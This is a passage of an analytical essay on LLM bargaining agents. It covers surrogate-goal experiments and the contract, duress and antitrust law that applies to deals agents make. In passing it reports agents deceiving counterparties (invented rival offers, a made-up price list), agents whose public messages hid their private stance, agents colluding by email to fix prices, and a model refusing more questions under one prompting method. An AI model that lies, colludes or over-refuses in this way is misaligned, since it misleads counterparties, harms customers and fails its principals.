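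All of this assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the second assumption can fail when the names of the options influence people's choices. An LLM agent reads a threat as text, so it may respond differently to "burn 100 dollars" than to "attack your business".

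### Getting a language model to respond identically

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested this with 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In a third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The agent can only give in or refuse.

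The researchers first had to make the models react sensibly to ordinary threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, because an agent that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that in the text the models learned from, a person who makes an odd threat usually has some reason to think it will work. They wrote a long prompt with examples of threats to accept and threats to ignore, and then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

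- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples in which it answers a threat to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** A program asks the model whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If so, it asks the model in a fresh conversation to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and in another fresh conversation to respond to the rewritten text.
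- **Three steps with a trained translator.** The researchers also fine-tune the model that does the rewriting.

The fresh conversations matter because a model that has been told the threat is harmless may be less likely to give in. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives only ScamCo's rumours, not the real threat to burn money.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and estimated how often the model gave in. For each scenario, they calculated the difference between the model's rate of giving in to the surrogate threat with the method in place and its original rate for the ordinary threat. The score is the average of the squared differences, corrected for the chance variation from sampling only 20 answers. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

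Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The order of the top two is uncertain. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested it on 32 scenarios kept out of training. With the three-step method, the same model refused to do the translation so often that it produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The gap between these two methods and prompting is more reliable because it appeared with each model.

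A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the agent does, and the three-step method came closest to meeting this requirement. The researchers wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it did not. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

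The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, so the models were about two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. A current model might follow the simple prompt much better, but it might also notice more quickly that burned money does no harm, and refuse for that reason. The three-step method should depend less on the model's age, because it keeps that information out of the final decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its 2026 research agenda that current models are still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, which is another reason not to rely on the simple prompt.

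### Why would Alice switch?

The researchers wrote the threats themselves and tested how the target responds to them. No agent played Alice, the threatener, so the experiment cannot show whether a threatening agent would choose the harmless threat.

In the worked example, she has no reason to switch. Both threats earn her 110 dollars, and she may stay with the adverts out of habit. Small errors in the agent's responses can also give her a reason not to switch. If it gives in to burned money 67% of the time instead of 70%, the harmless threat earns her only 101 dollars and she will prefer the adverts. This 3-point gap counts as a good result in the experiment. An error in the other direction would have encouraged her to switch, but both errors give the same squared difference.

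Bob can fix this by making the harmless threat slightly more effective. If his agent gives in to it 71% of the time, Alice earns 113 dollars by switching and Bob's expected loss is 213, so he gives up 3 dollars to save 117. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends such a small inducement. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the opposite adjustment, making the agent give in to ordinary threats slightly less often. That changes how the agent treats threateners who have never heard of its surrogate goal, which Bob may regret if they are common.

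Alice also has to believe that the agent really minds the burned money. If she doesn't, she will threaten the adverts instead, which leaves Bob where he started. Baumann objects to only pretending that the agent has a surrogate goal, because Alice might see through the pretence. But an agent that really has the goal has a motive to hide it, because nobody will threaten to burn money without knowing that the agent cares. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it, or to give an AI system the goal from the start.

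An agent's own word is weak evidence of what it wants. In the road-sharing experiment, Zhou and colleagues looked at turns on which an agent's private note dismissed the other side while its public message sounded accommodating. The agent publicly claimed less than its private target on 39.5% of these turns. On the rest, its message was friendlier but its claim was no lower. Alice would do better to inspect the agent's software. The three-step method might suit this, since Bob could show her the program that does the translation. But she would also need to know that he was running that program and could not overrule it, because once she threatened to burn her money, he would want to tell his agent to refuse.

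*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that the other side can check afterwards, which requires less of the parties than disclosing their software in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that disclosing software can also make aggressive commitments more credible, not only cooperative ones.

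### More threats than before

Bob saves 120 dollars per threat if he receives as many threats as before. He loses money overall only if threats become more than 57% more common, since 330 is 1.57 times 210. Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. Making threats more attractive helps extortionists, and if threats become less attractive, extortionists may want to punish people for adopting a surrogate goal.

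This balance is hard to get right because Bob doesn't know what the adverts really cost Alice. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem by assuming that only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation. Suppose one rival's adverts also bring in new customers, so that a 100-dollar campaign has a net cost of 60 dollars. That rival earns 122 dollars from threatening adverts and only 110 from threatening to burn 100 dollars, so it will keep threatening adverts.

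A second rival would gain only 50 dollars from Bob's departure, and its customers dislike smear campaigns, so running the adverts would cost it 140 dollars. Threatening to run them would give it an expected loss of 7 dollars (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 140), so it leaves Bob alone. Burning 100 dollars in private would offend nobody, and threatening to do that is worth 5 dollars to the rival. The surrogate goal, which failed to deflect the first rival, therefore leads this one to make a threat too, and Bob's expected loss from it rises from zero to 210.

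Bob can try to choose a surrogate whose drawbacks for the threatener rise and fall with those of the real threat, as Baumann recommends. For example, a public act of waste would embarrass a rival more than a private one. But a surrogate that resembles an attack on Bob too closely begins to harm him.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a related worry that whoever sets the demands may hold out for more if they expect failed talks to be harmless, just as people with fire insurance may take more risks with fire. An agent that would have asked for half of a contested sum might ask for 60% once it can count on a safe Pareto improvement. Its counterparty, expecting this, may then refuse to take part. One answer is to require that each side's demands stay what they would have been without the other's participation, but researchers have not settled exactly how to define that condition or how to check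 it.

### Threats with no harmless equivalent

Burning money can replace the adverts because both cost Alice 100 dollars and gain her nothing directly. But many of the threats that agents actually make benefit the threatener when carried out. A wholesaler with its own vending machine wins some of a rival's customers when it cuts off the rival's supply, and a fast-pricing shop that matches a price cut is making its most profitable response. Such a threatener would have to give up a profitable move to burn money, so no surrogate can be as attractive to it unless the target pays the difference.

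Responses can be hard to translate as well. In the experiment, the agent could only give in or refuse, and each response means the same thing for both threats. A real business could also respond to hostile adverts with its own campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what the corresponding response to burned money would be, but have no general answer. They suggest that a better test would directly measure how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

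Surrogate goals can also be harder to use when one threat affects several targets. Suppose Alice's adverts would attack all ten restaurants on a street, and each owner has given an agent a different surrogate goal. One campaign would then be cheaper for Alice than ten separate harmless threats. If all ten owners choose the same surrogate, an owner whom the adverts would barely have harmed may end up giving in to threats meant for the others. Baumann proposes that everyone choose surrogates that are as similar or different as their real interests are, but he admits that it is unclear how strangers would coordinate on this.

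A surrogate goal only works if the agent can recognise a threat. Baumann points out that threats are surprisingly difficult to separate from ordinary trade. For example, "Sixty, or I sell it to somebody else" can sound like a threat but may be ordinary bargaining. A forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond examines how language models tell threats from offers.

### Refusing every threat

A simpler option is for Bob to commit his agent never to give in. If Alice knows this and cares only about money, she has no reason to spend 100 dollars on adverts that won't change its decision. She makes no threat and Bob loses nothing, which is better for him than losing 210 dollars.

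The refusal policy fails when Alice threatens Bob anyway, because she hasn't heard of it, doesn't believe it or wants a reputation for following through. Bob then loses 400 dollars each time. Refusal is still better than a working surrogate goal if fewer than 52.5% of the rivals who would have threatened him still do so. It is better than his original agent, which loses 330 dollars per threat, if the share is below 82.5%. A well-known company with a public policy could probably keep the share below either threshold, but a small supplier dealing with strangers' agents might not, particularly when those agents can't check the instructions it gave its own agent.

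Refusal deprives Alice of a threat worth 110 dollars to her, whereas a surrogate goal does not. She might punish sellers who adopt a policy of refusal to deter others from doing the same, and Baumann notes that she would aim the punishment at their real interests. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly expect some people to resist any commitment that plainly leaves them worse off, out of fairness or to protect their reputation, but to tolerate one that does not.

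This is a reasonable argument for surrogate goals, but it does not show that Bob should prefer one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes an objection that Oesterheld himself has raised. The proof shows only that a safe Pareto improvement is better than letting the agents bargain in their usual way, but if Bob can commit his agent to a surrogate goal, he can choose among many other commitments too, such as refusing to give in to threats. Whether refusing would serve him better depends on how threateners react, and safe Pareto improvements were supposed to make that kind of prediction unnecessary.

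The two policies can also work together. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and the tougher policy afterwards, so that any punishment for toughness falls on the surrogate. The order matters because it determines who decides whether to refuse threats. If an agent that minds burned money decides, Alice can try to deter it by threatening to burn money, whereas only the adverts will deter Bob.

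### When both sides have committed

Surrogate goals are designed for cases where threats fail, which seem to be common between LLM agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents told to coerce a peer while scheduling a meeting often got their preferred time by making threats, but breakdowns in negotiation largely offset the gains.

If Bob's agent cannot give in and Alice's cannot back down, they lose a combined 500 dollars in every encounter. If Bob's agent has a surrogate goal that Alice trusts, she burns 100 dollars instead and Bob loses nothing. But Alice has to know about the goal before she commits herself, because an agent already bound to run adverts will run them.

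Talks can also fail without threats when both sides commit to incompatible demands, like Schelling's two letter-writers. Each side could promise to withdraw its demand if the other turned out to have made an incompatible one, but the Center on Long-Term Risk objects that an agent that makes this promise shows its opponent that demanding a lot is safe, so both have a reason to keep their commitments unconditional.

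*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes renegotiation as a way to limit the damage when talks fail. Each agent makes the same demand as before, but its program also commits it to accept a less damaging outcome if the talks fail and the other side's program has a similar clause. For example, the agents might simulate their fight and honour the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

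The choice of fallback determines whether the clause encourages greedy demands. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars, both demand 60, and a breakdown leads to a lawsuit that leaves each with nothing. If the fallback were an even split, an agent that demanded 60 would get 60 from an opponent that yielded and 50 from one that did not, so it would have little reason to ask for less. If the fallback instead gives each agent only what it would have got by accepting the other's demand, each receives 40 dollars and they throw away the other 20. An agent facing a demand for 60 then gets 40 whether it yields or insists, so it gains nothing by insisting, and both agents avoid the lawsuit.

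The 2024 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose such a clause for itself and would never do worse than if it conceded everything. One assumption is that an opponent who rejects the clause will not bargain harder because the other side has accepted it. Another is that each agent can verify how the other's program would have behaved against different opponents. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying whether the result holds without these assumptions. A short program with fixed rules could meet the verification requirement, but an LLM agent would be much harder to check, because even someone who has read its whole prompt cannot be sure how it would have answered a different message.

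## Contract law, competition law and developers' rules for bargaining agents

When a deal goes wrong, a court can usually work from a full record of what each LLM agent wrote, even if the agents were hard to check in advance.

Suppose a roaster sells a café 100 kilos of coffee a month at 10 dollars a kilo. The roaster's agent falsely tells the café's agent that another café has offered 13 dollars. It adds that deliveries will stop on Monday unless the café signs up for a year at 12.50. The café's agent accepts, which adds 3,000 dollars to the café's costs over the year, and the owner finds out when the first invoice arrives.

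### Who made the contract?

In the United States, the owner usually can't escape the contract by objecting that nobody at the café read the terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract. Under Ohio's version, they can do so even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. English courts reach a similar result without such a statute. They ask how the parties' words and conduct would look to a reasonable person, and a business that sends out an agent to accept offers appears to agree when the agent accepts one.

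The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, completed in 2024, rests on the same principle. The UN General Assembly passed its resolution on the 2024 text, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a further text meant to help Commonwealth countries enact it.

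Article 7 of the Model Law attributes the contract to the café, not its software. The law's guide treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, perhaps by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. A court would look at who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The café can't escape the contract merely because the outcome surprised it, though it may have a separate claim against the company that supplied the agent.

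The contract at 12.50 dollars would normally stand even if the café's owner had told the agent never to pay more than 11, because the roaster had no way of knowing about the limit. Some of the weaker models in Zhu and colleagues' simulations exceeded their budgets often enough for this to matter.

### When the price is an obvious error

However, Article 8, which countries may leave out, stops the other party from relying on an automated act if the agent's owner could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. An agreement to pay 125 dollars a kilo would probably meet both conditions, but one to pay 12.50 looks like an ordinary bad bargain. The article also covers outside interference, so it could help the victim of a prompt injection, particularly if the counterparty planted the text.

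The best-known court decision on such errors is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left B2C2's trading program with almost no market prices. The program used a price its programmer had set in advance and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit anybody's mistake, and ruled for B2C2. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

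Singapore's contract law is close to England's, so an English court would probably take the decision seriously, though it would not have to follow it. The majority's test suits a program whose owner writes its prices or formulas beforehand, but not an LLM agent, because nobody chose the price before the negotiation began. Mance's question and Article 8 are easier to apply, since both depend on what a reasonable person would have realised about the deal itself.

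Article 8 also affects an idea that Anthropic has reportedly explored, in which a user signs a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. A document that only the user and the agent see does not warn a counterparty. If the café shows the roaster a signed limit of 11 dollars, the roaster can hardly claim to have relied on an acceptance at 12.50, but it also learns that the café will pay up to 11. A safer document might disclose only which kinds of deal need a person's approval.

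### The lie about another buyer

The invented offer gives the café a better argument. American and English courts generally allow a party to undo a contract it made because of a false statement of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.*, a Massachusetts case from 1952, a landlord told a tenant who was paying $4,500 a year that somebody else had offered $10,000. The tenant agreed to pay that much, and the court held that he could sue over the lie.

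Claims about one's own limit are different. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to third parties, but a comment on the rules says that people do not ordinarily take statements about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact. The bread seller's "I can't go below $2.30" is close to this exception, while an invented rival offer is outside it. Schelling made a similar distinction between deception and posturing.

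The roaster might be liable even if it never told its agent to lie. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

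To undo the contract, the café doesn't have to show that anybody knew the statement was false, provided the statement was important enough. Fraud is harder to prove, because it requires knowledge or recklessness, and software has no state of mind in the legal sense. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for inferring the user's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but they left the matter to judges. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 avoids much of the difficulty, because the roaster has to pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The roaster would struggle to prove this if it had no rival offer in its records.

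The café also has to show that the lie influenced its agent, which may be easier to test than with a person. An expert could run the same agent a hundred times with the false offer and a hundred times without it. If the agent accepted 12.50 in 90 of the runs with the false offer and 30 of the runs without it, the lie clearly mattered. The test requires the same model and prompt, so both sides would need to have kept them. An agent that ignores unproven claims, as it usually should, protects its owner from the lie, but if it signs a bad contract for some other reason, the owner will find it harder to show that the lie influenced it.

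### When a threat becomes duress

The victim of economic duress can also undo the contract, but courts allow a great deal of hard bargaining. A court broadly asks whether the threat was illegitimate, whether it caused the victim to agree and whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. A seller may refuse to sell, hold out for more during a shortage or deal with somebody else. Claude Opus 4.6 did what any trader may do when it sold scarce stock to a desperate rival at a markup.

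The answer for the café depends on its old contract. If the roaster had already promised to deliver at 10 dollars until June, it is threatening to break a contract to get a better one. In *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), a delivery firm refused to keep carrying a small importer's goods to Woolworths at the agreed price. The importer depended on the Woolworths order and could not find another carrier in time, so it signed an agreement to pay more. An English court refused to enforce the higher price.

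If the café buys month by month, the roaster is free to stop supplying it, and the same message is probably lawful. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but only where the conduct is much worse than driving a hard bargain. Times Travel, a small agency, depended on selling the airline's tickets. The airline lawfully cut its supply, then offered new terms on condition that the agency drop its claim for unpaid commission, which the airline honestly believed it did not owe. The agency signed, and the court let the contract stand. A customer whom a wholesaler has made dependent on it could therefore expect little help from the courts.

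American law may go a little further. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of case law, treats some threats of lawful acts as improper when the resulting terms are unfair. These include threats that would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the threatener, such as the bicycle seller's threatened review, and threats made more effective by earlier unfair dealing. The vending-machine wholesaler would benefit from cutting off a rival, so the rival would have to point to earlier unfair dealing.

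Agents make it harder for a party claiming duress to prove that it had no alternative. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a New York court accepted that a military contractor had no other way to get its parts after it tried ten approved suppliers. The café's agent could write to fifty roasters in a minute. If one of them offers 11 dollars and can deliver on Monday, the café has no case for duress, because it can buy from that roaster instead of paying 12.50.

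Delay can also destroy a good claim. In the English case of *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), a shipping company paid a price increase under duress, waited about eight months after delivery to ask for the money back, and lost. An agent that pays each invoice without protest could lose its owner's claim in the same way. It should therefore tell a person about any threat as soon as it receives one.

A café that buys month by month therefore has a better case based on the false offer than on the threat. Either way, legal fees could easily exceed the 3,000 dollars at stake.

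### Price agreements that no person made

Contract law lets the victim of a bad deal get out of it. Customers who overpay because of a cartel were not party to the cartel's agreement, so they depend on competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits the agreement itself. In Vending-Bench Arena, three agents agreed by email to sell nothing below 2.15 dollars, and one cheated at once. If they had been acting for three real companies, the cheating would be no defence.

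Companies have already faced penalties for cartels that software carried out. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371. People at Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had set their repricing software accordingly. If software agents had made the agreement themselves, the firms would probably still be liable, since they chose the agents and took the profits, but criminal intent would be harder to prove.

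Keeping quiet can also be risky. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking platform sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless they distanced themselves from it. An agent that is offered a truce should therefore refuse in writing and tell its owner. The case did not address whether a company "knows" about a message that only its agent has read.

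High prices without any agreement are mostly lawful, so competition law mostly doesn't cover the GPT-4 sellers that avoided price wars without communicating, or Brown and MacKay's fast shop. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, partly closes this gap. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as one with at least two users that draws on competitor data. The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. Paul Weiss reports that a companion law, SB 763, adds civil penalties and raises the maximum criminal penalties.

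Lawyers disagree about how much the law has changed. A Mondaq commentary notes that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may prohibit little that was legal before. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, likewise think the law prohibits the same conduct but sets an easier standard for bringing a case. By contrast, Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats coercion as a new basis for liability.

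The easier standard may matter most in cases involving agents. A plaintiff no longer has to plead facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the sellers, so more cases should reach the stage where companies hand over their records. Those records may contain an agent's own notes, with explicit statements such as "the collusion held perfectly" that few human conspirators write down. Morgan Lewis notes that it is uncertain whether federal courts will apply the new standard.

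The new ban on coercion covers much less than what Brown and MacKay call coercion. Their fast shop runs its own rule, so the algorithm isn't common, and it doesn't recommend a price to anyone. The ban would more naturally apply to a software vendor that punished customers for departing from its suggested prices. If a court read the definition literally, two shops whose agents run on the same LLM and read each other's prices might count as sharing a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

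### What consumer authorities expect

Consumers who bargain with a company's agent have more protection than businesses do. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. An agent must not mislead customers by what it says or leaves out. If a shop's agent invented a rival bidder to hurry a customer, the shop could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate the customer. The fining power dates from April 2025, according to Pinsent Masons. The CMA also advises firms to test agents before deployment, have a person check their decisions regularly, and correct problems quickly.

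This guidance is about consumers. A small supplier negotiating with Walmart's chatbot is a business, so it has to rely mainly on the general rules about lies and duress.

### What developers tell their agents to do

American rules for forming contracts through software agents are more than 25 years old. When Anthropic published Project Deal in April 2026, it wrote that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", according to TechWyse's *Anthropic's Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, which is too strong a claim about contract formation. There is much less law on how loyal or skilled an agent must be.

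In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of that report, adds that the company was considering how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". According to 凤凰网, Anthropic was also working on norms for negotiations between models. These claims all come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

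Anthropic's constitution, a document released in January 2026 that describes how Claude should behave, asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also asks Claude to avoid practically all lies, which is stricter than the standard for American lawyers, who may bluff about what they would accept. Claude models have still lied in tests, as the bread seller's lie and Opus 5.5's invented price list show.

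Other developers' published policies deal mostly with abuse by users. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for deceit, fraud, threats or intimidation, and Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans fraud and other deceptive conduct. Either policy would cover the roaster's invented offer if the roaster had asked for it. The policies are less clear about a lie the agent thinks up while following an instruction to get a good price, and they don't settle whether a threat to stop deliveries is intimidation or ordinary business.

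### Loyal to one side, fair to the other

A client who sends an agent to bargain expects it to take the client's side. The cooperative agents in Project Swap that settled for worse books gave up value that belonged to their clients. A duty to aim for a fair price would also be hard to follow, because two agents with the same idea of fairness can disagree about what the item is worth, as they do in Xie's model. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on false offers, are easier to follow and check.

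The argument for a wider duty is that a lawyer usually faces another lawyer, while a company's agent may face thousands of people with no one to represent them. According to *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026), the CMA has warned that shopping agents could also be disloyal to their own users, steering them towards worse deals that benefit the companies behind the agents.

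A ban on ruthless instructions would probably do principals little harm, but it wouldn't help the weaker side much. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus brought about six times as much improvement. Most of the inequality therefore comes from the choice of model, which the ban wouldn't affect.

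Disclosure wouldn't necessarily remove it. The CMA wants firms to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. But the label doesn't show how good the agent is, and it can hurt the side it is meant to protect. The Osaka students became less willing to punish a low offer when they knew it came from a model. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, players labelled as AI got worse terms, so a small supplier that has to declare its agent could lose out. Telling users which tier of model their own agent uses seems more useful, since the people with the weaker agent in Project Deal could not tell from their results that it was weaker.

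Anthropic's researchers suggest a minimum standard for agents like the one for American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and look for the best available price. An agent might need a similar certificate and a test of whether it has understood its client. This would be useful because a fairly simple exam would catch models that accept loss-making contracts, as the weakest ones did in the supply-contract experiment. It would not close the gap between adequate and excellent agents, and if certification were expensive, small firms might end up with no agent.

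A right to a human negotiator could hurt the suppliers whom Walmart's staff never had time to call. If the company had to provide a person on request, it might go back to offering them a standard contract. California's requirement that a clinician make certain medical denials is easier to justify, because the patient needs a decision whether a person or software makes it.

The café would gain more from a right to have a person review the deal after the agents have finished. A marketplace could, for example, let a person on either side cancel any contract worth more than 1,000 dollars within two days, before it becomes final. The Model Law allows parties to agree on such procedures. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for businesses that use automated systems,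 though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026. A buyer could use the two-day delay to shop around with the seller's offer in hand, but the owner would see the 12.50 before the contract was final and could ring the other café.
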